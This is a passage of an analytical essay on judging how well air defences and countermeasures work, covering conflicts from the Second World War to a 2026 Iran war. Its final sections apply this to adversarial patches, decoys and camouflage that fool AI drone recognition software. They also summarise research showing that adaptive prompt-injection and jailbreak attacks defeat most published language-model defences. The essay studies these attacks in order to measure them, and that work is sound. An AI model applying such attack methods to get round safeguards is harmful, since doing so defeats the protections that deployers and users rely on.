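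Ships' captains are also limited to the weapons they have on board. Short-range missiles are cheaper but cannot protect merchant ships some distance away. When the destroyer USS Gravely used its guns against an incoming cruise missile, the shells were probably cheaper than their target, but the missile came within a mile of the ship, which made the risk much greater.

Still, a poor cost exchange matters if the shooting goes on long enough. Even if a defender benefits from every shot, it can run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. CSIS accepts that the United States cannot shoot down every Houthi missile indefinitely, and regards air defence as a way to gain time.

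### Missions accomplished

Counting missions accomplished means judging whether the bombers destroyed their targets or the defenders protected them. The answer depends on how broadly the mission is defined. In Linebacker II, American aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs despite the missiles. The campaign achieved its purpose when North Vietnam agreed to resume talks, but Werrell notes that the final treaty differed little from the terms agreed in October. Neither outcome is a measure of how well the jamming worked.

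The measure is more useful when the mission is narrow and many similar attacks can be compared. Early in the Second World War, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some ships, but guns were scarce and the crews had little training. The crews shot down an attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks, and officials argued for nearly a year over whether the guns were worth their cost.

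Analysts then compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or had not used it. In low-level attacks, bombers were considerably less accurate against ships that fired back, and their attacks were less than half as likely to sink the ship. Dive-bombing attacks showed the same pattern. The guns were there to protect the ships, so this result settled the argument for keeping them, even though a count of shells per aircraft downed would have supported removing them.

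The comparison could exaggerate the guns' benefit. A crew caught by surprise might not have had time to fire, and a bomber that surprised a ship might have aimed better whether or not the ship had a gun. Comparing all armed ships with all unarmed ones, including armed ships whose crews never fired, would reduce that problem. But even if surprise explains part of the difference, the guns could have saved many ships while hitting very few aircraft.

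## The 1973 war and later conflicts

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to win back land they had lost in 1967. Their missile crews had to keep the Israeli air force off the advancing troops, a job much like that of the gunners on Britain's merchant ships. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) concludes that the crews did this well, mainly by spoiling Israeli attacks, but it calls the Egyptian defences "dismal" when judged by the number of aircraft they shot down.

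Egypt had built a belt of missiles along the Suez Canal, with about 30 firing units of SA-2s, 20 of SA-3s (a Soviet missile designed for lower targets) and 10 of SA-6s. Israeli pilots had learned to handle the SA-2 so well that the CIA considered it little threat. Western air forces had never faced the SA-6 in combat. It travelled on a tank chassis, so it could keep up with an army, and its radar used frequencies that Israel's jammers did not cover.

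### Israeli losses by date and front

Israel lost 109 aircraft in the war, including 51 on each front. The table uses the CIA's figures. The last row is an estimate based on the agency's statement that Israel had flown just over 84 per cent of its strike sorties against Syria by 13 October.

| Front and dates | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, 6–9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69% |
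| Egyptian, 10–24 October | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29% |
| Syrian, 6–13 October | 43 | 1,541 (strikes only) | 2.79% |
| Syrian, 14–24 October | 8 | about 290 (strikes only) | about 2.7% |

The Syrian loss rates are too high for a fair comparison with the Egyptian ones because they include six fighters lost on non-strike sorties but leave non-strike sorties out of the sortie count. Across all sorties of the war, Israel's loss rate was 1.80 per cent over Syria and 0.61 per cent over Egypt.

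Syria had 37 missile battalions to Egypt's 130, but achieved three times Egypt's rate. The CIA doubts that Syrian crews were better, since both countries had the same Soviet weapons and similar training. It attributes the difference to Syrian tanks being close to Israeli towns, which meant Israeli pilots had to attack them however strong the defences were. Over the Suez Canal, the pilots had more choice about which risks to take.

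Even on 7 October, the worst day on the Egyptian front, Israel lost aircraft on only 2.86 per cent of its sorties. The rate had been 3.9 per cent on the first day of the 1967 war, when Egypt had far fewer missiles. But Israel had 354 aircraft in 1973 and flew them several times a day, so a modest loss rate used up the force quickly. Werrell puts losses in the first week at 78 to 90 aircraft. The CIA's figures imply at least 75, more than a fifth of the force.

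Some higher claims are hard to believe. Kopp cites a figure of 303 Israeli aircraft lost in combat, which would have left Israel with about 50 of its original aircraft. The magazine Army Aviation repeated a Dutch UN observer's report that SA-6s had brought down 30 aircraft over Syria in one day. Werrell cites a US Army study that credits all the larger Arab missiles with 40 aircraft on both fronts over the whole war. By that count, the observer's figure would leave only ten for the rest of the war.

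### The promised kill rate

According to Werrell, the Soviets promised a 97 per cent kill rate for the SA-6. At that rate, 41 SA-6s would have been enough to score all 40 of the larger missiles' kills. That is fewer than two missiles for each of the 25 SA-6 battalions that Egypt and Syria had acquired.

An article on the military history website Weapons and Warfare estimates that the Egyptians launched about 1,000 large missiles of all types and shot down 20 to 25 Israeli aircraft with them. That is 40 to 50 missiles per kill, compared with the five to ten that Soviet planners expected. The article is unsigned, which makes it weak evidence for the launch count, but its kill count is consistent with the Army study's total of 40 for both fronts.

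The 1,000 missiles include SA-2s and SA-3s, so the SA-6 may have done better than the average. But even if it scored all of Egypt's missile kills with only a tenth of the launches, its kill rate would have been at most 25 per cent.

The Soviet figure probably described a shot at a target that flew steadily, without jamming or warning. Israel fired its own missiles under conditions closer to these. The CIA reports that American-made Hawks shot down 22 Arab aircraft in 32 engagements, and it attributes this partly to the attackers' unskilful tactics and lack of electronic countermeasures. This is about 1.5 engagements per aircraft downed. An engagement can involve more than one missile, so the number of missiles fired per aircraft was probably higher, though it was still very low for a real war.

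Egyptian crews also hit many aircraft by mistake. Werrell writes that Egyptian SA-6s may have downed 40 Egyptian aircraft, and that Arab missiles overall destroyed more Arab than Israeli aircraft.

| What the ratio counts | Missiles per aircraft |
|---|---|
| The SA-6's promised kill rate of 97 per cent | 1.03 |
| Soviet planners' expectation | 5–10 |
| Egypt's large missiles and the Israeli aircraft they downed | 40–50 |
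| The same missiles, with 40 Egyptian aircraft added to the kills | 15–17 |

An engineer checking whether the missile worked could reasonably use the last row, since a missile that destroys a friendly aircraft has still tracked it, reached it and exploded in the right place. An Egyptian general would use the row above it. Israeli countermeasures may explain part of the gap between the two rows, but the Egyptian aircraft may also have been easier targets because they were flying low over their own batteries and had no reason to dodge.

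The shoulder-fired SA-7 did much worse. Weapons and Warfare estimates that Egypt fired 4,000 to 8,000 of them, and Werrell credits the SA-7 with downing two Israeli aeroplanes and six helicopters on both fronts together. Even if Egyptian missiles downed all eight, the ratio was between 500 and 1,000 missiles per aircraft, compared with 13.5 in Vietnam the year before. Weapons and Warfare gives a ratio of about 150, but it seems to divide the number of SA-7s by the number of aircraft that the larger missiles downed.

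A difference that large probably reflects the targets and the supply of missiles more than flares or other countermeasures. In Vietnam the SA-7 succeeded mainly against helicopters and slow aeroplanes, while over the canal most of its targets were jets that could outrun it. Egyptian infantry also had thousands of missiles and good reason to fire at any jet they saw. The ratio leaves out another 30 Israeli aeroplanes that the SA-7 only damaged. The missile usually hit the tail, and its small warhead seldom did enough damage to bring a jet down.

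### The first four days

No published count divides Egypt's 1,000 missiles by date, so the ratio for the first days of the war is unknown and could have been very different from the average of 40 to 50. Israel had suffered 63 per cent of its Egyptian-front losses by 9 October. If the same share of the larger missiles' kills came by that date, they brought down about 14 aircraft in the first four days and eight in the remaining 15.

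If the crews fired the same number of missiles each day, they would have used about 210 for the first 14 aircraft and 790 for the other eight, so the ratio would have risen from 15 missiles per aircraft to 99. If they fired half of their missiles in the first four days, it would have risen from 36 to 63. In both cases, the ratio for the whole war is 45.

Alternatively, the ratio may never have changed. If the crews fired 63 per cent of their missiles by 9 October, they needed about 45 per kill throughout, and Israel's loss rate fell sixfold because each sortie drew fewer missiles. Some evidence supports this explanation. On 10 October the Israeli air force gave up trying to hit the Egyptian bridges over the canal, which were inside the best-defended area, and after that it flew mostly along the edges of the missile belt or beyond it.

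The Egyptians had good reason to think they were winning at that point. Troops and tanks were still crossing their bridges, and the Israelis had stopped attacking the bridges after losing 32 aircraft. That was a loss rate of under 2 per cent of sorties, which would have looked acceptable if the bridges had fallen.

### What Israel changed

The Israelis improvised quickly. According to Werrell, helicopter crews watched for launches and radioed warnings, and pilots released chaff from their speed brakes (panels that open to slow an aircraft) until they had proper dispensers. Some pilots attacked SA-6 launchers in very steep dives, because the missile took off at a low angle and could not easily hit an aircraft directly above. The Israelis also received better American jamming pods.

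The missile belt remained dangerous despite these measures. The Israelis made major raids inside it on six days between 14 and 20 October, and the CIA records seven F-4 Phantoms lost in 449 strike sorties. This loss rate of 1.56 per cent was more than twice the Phantom's average on the Egyptian front. Israeli losses fell from six aircraft in 263 strike sorties on 18 October to none in 357 the next day. The CIA suggests that a change in targets and tactics explains the difference.

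The decisive change came when Israeli troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October and began to overrun missile sites. Werrell cites an account in which a single armoured division destroyed 34 batteries, about half of those defending the canal. In the last four days of the war, the air force flew more strikes than in almost any other four-day period and lost one aircraft. An analyst who had only the rising ratio of missiles fired to aircraft downed could easily have credited the new pods and chaff instead of the ground attack.

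On the Syrian front, Werrell reports that the Israelis destroyed half of the missile batteries in four days and that the Syrians ran out of SA-6s, but the CIA concludes that Israel never broke the Syrian defences. The loss figures support the CIA's conclusion, since Israel lost aircraft at about the same rate per strike after 13 October as before it. However, Israel lost only eight aircraft in the second period, so the risk per strike could have halved without showing clearly in the figures.

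Israel's navy had a much clearer success. Three of the four Soviet Styx anti-ship missiles fired at an Israeli destroyer in 1967 had hit, as had eight of nine fired in a war between India and Pakistan. In 1973 the Egyptians and Syrians fired about 50 and hit nothing. Israeli crews turned their boats towards each missile to present a smaller target, fired chaff across its path and shot at it with guns.

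The ratio of missiles fired to hits is undefined when there are no hits. But if each missile had more than about a 6 per cent chance of hitting, the chance of 50 misses in a row would be less than one in 20. The earlier hit rate was 85 per cent, so luck cannot explain the change. The countermeasures were only partly responsible, because the Arab crews usually fired from maximum range, which gave the Israelis time to react, and then fled.

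### Lebanon and the Iran–Iraq War

In December 1983 the US Navy sent 28 attack aircraft against Syrian positions in Lebanon. Werrell recounts that the pilots used tactics from Vietnam and dropped flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles, but the Soviets had modified the missiles to ignore flares. The Syrians fired 40 to 50 missiles and shot down two aircraft.

The defenders fired 20 to 25 missiles per kill, a ratio slightly better for the Americans than the 1965 figure for North Vietnam. But the Americans lost 7 per cent of their force in this one raid, a higher rate than the B-52s suffered on their worst night over Hanoi. The ratio is also very uncertain because it depends on only two losses. By the Poisson method, 45 missiles and two kills are consistent with a long-run ratio from about 6 to 186. The Navy blamed the modified missiles and Israeli critics blamed American planning and inexperience,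 but one raid is not enough to determine who was right.

Iran and Iraq both had large stocks of modern missiles in their 1980–1988 war, but neither side used the bigger ones well. Werrell attributes this to shortages of spare parts, poor maintenance and poor training. A crew with a badly maintained radar will waste missiles even without jamming, so a high ratio of missiles fired to aircraft downed in this war would be weak evidence of effective countermeasures.

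Soldiers with portable missiles scored perhaps one hit for every 20 to 30 missiles fired. The number of missiles per kill must have been higher, since many aircraft survive a hit. Over Israel's two fronts in 1973, the SA-7 downed only about one in 16 of the aeroplanes it hit. At that rate, 20 to 30 missiles per hit would mean 320 to 480 per kill.

Even so, Werrell judges that portable missiles had a major effect on the air war, because they forced pilots to attack from higher up, where their bombing was less accurate. The height also partly explains why so few missiles hit. A portable missile reaches only a few miles, so soldiers get few good shots at aircraft that stay near or above that limit. If soldiers had stopped carrying the missiles because so few hit, pilots could have gone back to bombing from low altitude.

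### Stingers in Afghanistan

In the mid-1980s, the United States began sending its Stinger shoulder-fired missile to Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. It was faster than the SA-7 and harder to decoy, and it could hit an aircraft from the front. Werrell cites a US Army estimate that the guerrillas fired 340 Stingers and scored 269 hits, a success rate of 79 per cent.

*Even a fly won't fly*, a translated Russian article from Military Review, puts Soviet losses to all shoulder-fired missiles at 72 aircraft and helicopters between 1984 and 1989. Besides Stingers, the guerrillas used SA-7s, older American missiles and British ones. Even if Stingers caused all 72 losses, the guerrillas fired 4.7 Stingers for each Soviet aircraft downed, compared with 1.3 for each hit in the Army's estimate.

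The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because they count different things. The Soviet total excludes aircraft of the Afghan government, which reportedly lost 17 helicopters and five aeroplanes to Stingers in one offensive in late 1987. The Army counted hits rather than losses, and some damaged aircraft must have reached their bases. But for both figures to be right, at least 197 of the 269 hits must have been on Afghan government aircraft or on Soviet aircraft that survived. That seems a lot, particularly for a missile with a reputation for destroying what it hit.

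Neither side's figures are ideal. American observers could not watch most of the launches, so the estimate presumably relied heavily on guerrillas, who wanted more missiles and could mistake a flare or a hard turn for a hit. *Military Review* has a Russian point of view, and its writer admits that it was not always possible to tell which type of missile had hit an aircraft. Even so, a list of Soviet losses is harder to inflate than a list of claimed hits, just as Argentina's records were harder to inflate than the British claims for Rapier.

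The Army's figure is possible as a rate against helicopters. Even with the less capable SA-7, troops in Vietnam had needed fewer than two missiles per helicopter downed. Many of the Stinger's early targets were helicopters, and the guerrillas reportedly hit with their first 11 missiles.

Soviet crews responded by flying higher, attacking from farther away and cutting back on helicopter raids. These changes probably protected them well, but they need not have raised the number of Stingers fired per hit, because guerrillas do not fire expensive missiles when no target is in range. In a hypothetical example, guerrillas fire 100 missiles in one year and hit 79 aircraft. The next year the pilots keep their distance, and the guerrillas fire ten missiles and hit eight aircraft. The number of missiles fired per hit is almost unchanged, although hits have fallen by about 90 percent.

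The pilots' new caution was a large part of what the guerrillas wanted. Soviet air support had become much less useful to troops on the ground, and neither the 269 nor the 72 includes that effect. The US Air Force's chief of staff exaggerated it in February 1987, when he told Congress that 150 to 300 Stingers had "absolutely driven the Russian air force out of the skies". The guerrillas went on claiming aircraft for months afterwards.

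### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. Serbian crews had old SA-3 and SA-6 missiles and shot down two American aircraft, an F-117 stealth bomber and an F-16. American estimates put the number of missiles fired at about 700 to 850, or about 350 to 425 per aircraft downed.

By that measure, it was one of the worst performances by any missile force. The figure is very imprecise because it rests on only two kills, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent range is around 100 missiles per aircraft downed. Kopp attributes the poor result to stand-off jamming, anti-radar missiles and stealth. NATO pilots also stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, out of reach of most portable missiles, and the launch count probably includes many of these.

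The average describes none of the batteries well. According to Kopp, one SA-3 battery under Lieutenant-Colonel Zoltan Dani shot down both aircraft and damaged another F-117. No other battery in the country had a confirmed kill, so the ratio is undefined for them. Dani had drilled his crew in a simulator for weeks before the war. During the war, he moved the battery as often as he could and let the radar transmit only briefly. Luck may have contributed to his success, but such an uneven result would be surprising if all the crews had been equally dangerous.

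Other Serbian crews also survived by hiding, moving and keeping their radars off. NATO fired 743 anti-radar missiles at them and, in Kopp's judgement, did very little damage. Missiles fired per radar destroyed would therefore show the Serbs easily winning that contest, while missiles fired per aircraft downed would show NATO easily winning the one between Serbian missiles and NATO aircraft.

Both results came from keeping the Serbian radars off, which hid the batteries but left their missiles without guidance. Like the Shrikes over North Vietnam, NATO's anti-radar missiles protected its aircraft even when they hit nothing. The batteries remained a threat to the last day, so NATO had to keep sending jammers and anti-radar aircraft with its bombers.

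Kopp contrasts Serbia with Iraq in 1991 and Lebanon in 1982. In Iraq, American-led forces broke a larger defence that had similar missiles in a few hours. In Lebanon, Israel destroyed 17 of 19 Syrian batteries on the first day, so there is almost no ratio of missiles to aircraft to compute. Kopp argues that the Serbs were better trained. Training must have mattered, but Serbia also has more hills, forest and cloud than the Iraqi desert, which make launchers harder to find.

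### Ukraine

In Ukraine the target is sometimes a missile that has its own countermeasures. Ukraine uses the American Patriot against Russian ballistic missiles, which normally follow a predictable arc. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia had improved its missiles so that they could change course in flight, and that Ukrainian crews were struggling to stop them.

The Centre for Information Resilience, a research group in London, used Ukrainian air force reports to calculate the share of Russian ballistic missiles that Ukraine intercepted. The share fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September, according to results published by the Financial Times that October. Russia therefore fired about 2.7 ballistic missiles for each one intercepted in August and about 17 in September.

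The change is large and sudden enough to suggest that the Russian modifications worked. But an interception rate is the share of Russia's missiles that Ukraine shot down, while missiles per kill is the number of Patriots Ukraine fired for each Russian missile they destroyed. Ukraine has good reason to keep the number of Patriots it fires secret, since Russia could use it to estimate how many Ukraine has left.

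The two measures can move differently. The numbers below are invented, apart from the interception rates.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Russian missiles launched | 100 | 100 |
| Those within reach of a Patriot battery with missiles to spare | 60 | 10 |
| Patriots fired, at two per target | 120 | 20 |
| Russian missiles destroyed | 37 | 6 |
| Interception rate | 37% | 6% |
| Patriots per kill | 3.2 | 3.3 |

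In this example, the Patriot works as well in September as in August, but the interception rate falls sharply because Russia aims at places the Patriots do not cover or because Ukraine runs short of interceptors. Ukraine had few Patriot batteries and was often short of interceptors, so these factors could explain some of the real drop. To separate their effect from that of Russia's modifications, an analyst would need to know which Russian missiles the crews fired at.

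The effect of Russian jamming on guided shells is easier to judge. The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself using satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that it hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and that six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming, it hit them 6 per cent of the time.

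The number of Excalibur shells fired per hit rose from 1.4 to about 17 in six weeks, a twelvefold increase. The SA-2's ratio over North Vietnam took about three years to rise sixfold. The Excalibur figures are also easier to interpret than the SA-2's, because the gunners know how many shells they have fired, the target is usually standing still, and a drone can often film where the shell lands.

Some doubts remain despite those advantages. Gunners may have moved on to targets nearer to Russian jammers, or fired at longer range. Some misses also come from wrong coordinates and would happen without jamming. But such errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop in six weeks, because they would have had to grow enormously at the same time as the jamming. The record also tends to end once a countermeasure succeeds. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Ukraine had stopped using the shells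 because so few hit, and gunners who have stopped firing cannot tell whether a later change of frequency or software has restored the old accuracy.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged from then until early October. The service compiled the list from news reports and official statements, and the numbers may still change.

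The headline figure of 81 aircraft overstates the strength of the air defence. Of these, 49 were drones, including 45 MQ-9 Reapers, which are slow US surveillance and strike aircraft. The other 32 were crewed types, and most of them were not hit by Iranian fire in flight.

| What happened to the crewed aircraft | Number |
|---|---|
| Brought down over Iran or nearby waters, apparently by enemy fire | 3 |
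| Damaged in flight over Iran | 2 |
| Shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait | 3 |
| Damaged on the ground by Iranian attacks on air bases | 15 |
| Destroyed by American forces during rescue operations | 6 |
| Involved in crashes or other incidents | 3 |

The three aircraft in the first row were an F-15E fighter, an A-10 attack aircraft and an Apache helicopter. The United States also lost three F-15Es to friendly fire, as many crewed aircraft as it lost to Iran's defences. Of the 15 aircraft damaged at air bases, eight were F-15s that were lightly damaged and later returned to service. One of the United States' few E-3 radar aircraft took a direct hit.

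The Congressional Research Service gives no count of the missiles Iran fired, but a hypothetical total of 500 is enough to show the effect of the definitions.

| Which aircraft count as kills | Number | Missiles per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft that enemy fire apparently brought down | 3 | 167 |
| Those and the three MQ-1 drones reported shot down | 6 | 83 |
| Those and all the other drones | 52 | 9.6 |
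| Those and the friendly-fire losses | 55 | 9.1 |
| Those and the aircraft damaged on the ground | 70 | 7.1 |
| All 81 on the list | 81 | 6.2 |

Most of the difference comes from whether drones are counted. With 500 launches, excluding drones makes the same air defence look more than twice as effective per missile as Serbia's, while counting them all makes it look better than North Vietnam's in 1965. Friendly fire and aircraft hit on the ground have much less effect once drones are counted. If drones are excluded, adding the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait would halve the ratio.

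Aircraft damaged at their bases or lost to friendly fire belong in a count of American aircraft lost or damaged in the war, but not in a score for Iran's surface-to-air missiles. The drones are harder to classify. Iran used weapons to shoot some of them down, and destroying a drone ended its surveillance or attacks. But commanders send drones where they would not risk a crew, so a high number of drone losses may partly result from protecting pilots.

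A single ratio for drones and crewed aircraft would mostly reflect how many drones the Americans sent. The SA-7 ratio for Vietnam had the same kind of fault because it combined helicopters with Phantoms.

Even separate ratios would need more information than the list contains. The figure of 45 Reapers comes from a news article in which three American officials said the military had lost at least that many in operations against Iran. The list does not break down these losses by cause, such as missiles, guns or accidents. It also does not identify the weapons used against the three crewed aircraft that enemy fire apparently brought down, so surface-to-air missiles could have downed anywhere from none to all three.

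## Shots, kills and misses when the target of deception is an AI system

In Ukraine, both armies fly small explosive drones into vehicles and trenches, and the number of drones launched per target hit is a measure much like missiles per kill. Some of these drones carry software that recognises targets in the camera's picture or follows one until impact. People on the ground can try to fool that software with paint or decoys, much as American pilots used jamming and chaff against Fan Song radars.

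An adversarial input is an object, marking or signal designed to make an AI system misjudge what it senses. The table compares the use of such an input against a drone with the older contest between missiles and aircraft.

| Missile against aircraft | Drone with recognition software against vehicle |
|---|---|
| The crew fires a missile | The operator launches a drone, or the software examines an image |
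| The missile brings down the aircraft | The drone hits a real military vehicle |
| The missile flies past | The drone hits something else or nothing, or the software fails to detect a vehicle in view |
| Jamming, false signals and chaff | Adversarial inputs, including decoys |

The two choices in the first row lead to different measures. Counting launches gives drones per hit, which armies and manufacturers like to quote. Counting images gives a measure closer to the attack success rate that laboratories usually report, which is the share of attempts to fool an AI system that succeed in a test. The "attacker" in such a test is whoever is trying to fool the system, which on the battlefield is usually the side hiding from the drone.

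Suppose that paint makes the software miss a share *a* of the trucks it would otherwise have found (the attack success rate), and that every drone that finds nothing is lost. The number of drones per hit then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). An attack success rate of 42 per cent would have the same effect as Rambo's rise from 35 missiles per kill to 60, and a rate of 90 per cent would multiply the ratio by ten. In practice the two measures are much less closely related, mainly because many failures to detect a target never lead to a launch.

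### What each kind of deception leaves behind

Deception can make a recognition system overlook a real target, attack a decoy, or attack a protected object such as an ambulance.

When software overlooks a target, usually nobody records the miss. A reconnaissance drone passes over a painted truck, the software marks nothing, and the operator looks elsewhere. The drone may have stored hours of video that includes the truck, but nobody has a reason to search it, and the truck's driver may not know that a drone was there. By contrast, an SA-2 that missed still left a smoke trail and a guidance signal, so someone could count it. An attack drone that runs out of battery while searching counts as a launch without a hit, but in the records it is indistinguishable from one lost to jamming.

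A drone attack on a decoy leaves plenty of evidence, but the attacker is likely to misread it. The drone's video shows what looks like a launcher and then an explosion, so the attacker records a kill. The defender can inspect the wreckage and see that the drone hit a decoy.

When an attack hits a protected object, there are often witnesses, so the mistake is more likely to become known. Human crews also make this mistake. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, about 65 refugees died when NATO attacked what its airmen thought was a military convoy, according to DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*. Deception can also make a real target look protected. NDU Press (2019) published a NATO pilot's account of Serbian forces driving between villages in civilian vehicles, which the pilots were forbidden to attack.

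The next table uses invented numbers. In the first row, reconnaissance drones fly over 100 trucks and the software detects 80. The operators send one attack drone at each detected target, and half of those drones hit. In the second row, paint halves the number of trucks detected. In the third, the owners also put out 40 decoys, and the software classifies them all as trucks.

| | Drones launched | Trucks hit | Decoys hit | Drones per hit, as recorded | Drones per truck hit |
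|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 80 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Paint | 40 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Paint and decoys | 80 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

The recorded ratio is two in every row. The paint saves 20 trucks without changing the ratio, because operators do not launch drones at trucks they have not found. The decoys waste 40 drones, but the operators count the decoys as trucks, so the ratio stays the same. The operators would therefore have no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong.

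### Printed patterns outdoors

Researchers have measured overlooked targets mostly in laboratories. In a common experiment, they put a computer-generated pattern, called a patch, on a person or vehicle and check whether a detector still finds that person or vehicle. In a digital test, they paste the patch into an image file. In a physical test, they print it and photograph it, so lighting, distance, viewing angle and the printer's colours affect the result.

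An adversarial patch can lose much of its effect when it is printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested two kinds of patch on two widely used detectors and recorded their average confidence that an object was present.

| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

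The printed patches kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the digital patches' effect. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily prevent detection, because software normally reports an object when its confidence passes some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still have detected the average object even with the digital patches.

Other patterns survive printing better. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is closer to the military case because it tested patches on real cars, filmed from the air in a car park and a side street. With a patch, the detector's score for a car fell to between 0.197 and 0.746 of its score without one, depending on the car and the conditions. A patch placed around the car did best in the digital tests, but one placed on the car generally did better outdoors.

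That experiment recorded video at 25 frames per second, which makes hiding harder because a ten-second pass gives the software 250 chances to detect the car. If a pattern fools the software in 99 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of fooling it in all 250 is only about 8 per cent. The real chance is probably a good deal higher, because successive frames look much alike. A success rate per image doesn't account for this similarity, or for whether the software reacts to one detection or waits for several in a row.

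Distance and light change the results too. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers took 540 phone pictures of a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, rose from 60 per cent right beside the patch to 85 per cent at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the patch. The researchers tested defences that find patches and remove them from the image. One that had done well in digital tests fell behind several others outdoors because it tended to mistake people for patches.

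*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch 24 centimetres square, which worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Each combination of distance and angle had 20 trials. That is careful by the standards of the field, but if 18 of 20 trials succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate still runs from 68 to 99 per cent. A drone's camera would also have to find its target from much farther away than 1.5 metres.

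A paper on "physical" camouflage may test its patterns in simulation rather than on a painted object. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) evaluated its patterns on a car in a driving simulator, from eight heights and every two degrees around the car. These 1,440 viewpoints are far more than most outdoor tests include, but the simulator leaves out mud and faded paint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study of patterns in military colours, expressly does not claim that its patterns would hide anyone in the real world, because it did not test printing, colour matching or the way clothing folds.

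### Attackers who adapt

These experiments mostly test a fixed pattern against a fixed detector, but in a countermeasure contest both change. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method to beat it, as the North Vietnamese did when they moved Fan Song's frequency outside the band the pods were jamming.

The clearest measurements of how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence come from language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than from image recognition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful material, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time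 against most of the 12.

One of the defences marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Known attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that adjusted its attempts to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

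The low scores were accurate for the attacks the original researchers had tried, but they poorly predicted what would happen once somebody had a reason to try something else. A jamming pod could score equally well if it were tested only against last year's radar frequencies.

This result may not carry over to the battlefield, for two reasons. First, the study allowed its attackers large amounts of computing power because it tested whether a defence could be beaten, not how long that would take. In a war, a defence that lasts three months may be well worth having. Second, attackers in a laboratory learn the result of every attempt, and some of their methods use the model's internal scores. A truck driver learns only that the truck came back, which is weak evidence that the paint works because of survivor bias.

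However, image recognition has a similar history. Nasr and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken image defences published at leading conferences. Armies can also obtain each other's software. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a Russian intelligence study of a damaged Bumblebee, a Ukrainian-operated drone with autonomous features. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine built some of its recognition software by retraining publicly available models. A Russian laboratory could develop patterns to fool the public versions, although retraining might make those patterns less effective.

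Adaptation also helps the side with the drones. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple describes Russian military vehicles painted in bold stripes like those on First World War ships, apparently to confuse Ukraine's AI-guided drones. AI specialists told Chapple that any vivid pattern would not work for long. Once Ukrainian engineers have enough pictures, they can train the software to recognise striped trucks, and the stripes may then make a truck easier to find than plain green paint would.

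### When two success rates can be compared

If one pattern fools a detector 65 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the first is not necessarily better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the same two numbers for methods of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests. They argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, a comparison that would be unfair however many patients took part.

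People who test AI systems often make a mistake of this kind by counting attempts differently. One test may give the attacker a single try at each request, while another gives 50 tries and counts a success if any of them works. If every try has a 5 per cent chance of working, the success rate is 5 per cent in the first test and 92 per cent in the second, for the same attack on the same system. As with missile salvos, the higher figure depends on the tries being independent. If 5 per cent of requests always work and the rest never do, 50 tries do no better than one.

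An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that this is a practical problem. They ran 100 harmful requests repeatedly while varying the randomness of a model's answers. The average success rate for single tries stayed mostly flat, except at the highest randomness settings, but the chance of success came to vary widely between requests. Trying each request once would barely reveal this change, while counting the best of many tries could give a very different success rate.

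A person or program also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and the judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of the failures, the measured success rate will be about 6 per cent, and most of the recorded successes will be false. A larger test would only measure this wrong rate more precisely. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. They warn that even their own rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they kept each original paper's method of evaluation.

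The patch experiments are even harder to combine. One reports average confidence, another a ratio of scores, another average precision and another an attack success rate. They also use different objects, distances and detectors. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the patterns, let alone for predicting how many trucks a drone would overlook.

### Tanks claimed in Kosovo

Field evidence on decoys is older and better than that on adversarial patterns, but most of it involves people looking at a landscape or a screen. The Kosovo war is the best-documented case because investigators could visit the places NATO had bombed.

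NATO pilots claimed 181 hits on tanks. After the war, a team under Brigadier General John Corley checked these claims against cockpit video, photographs, interviews and site visits. The Independent reported the results.

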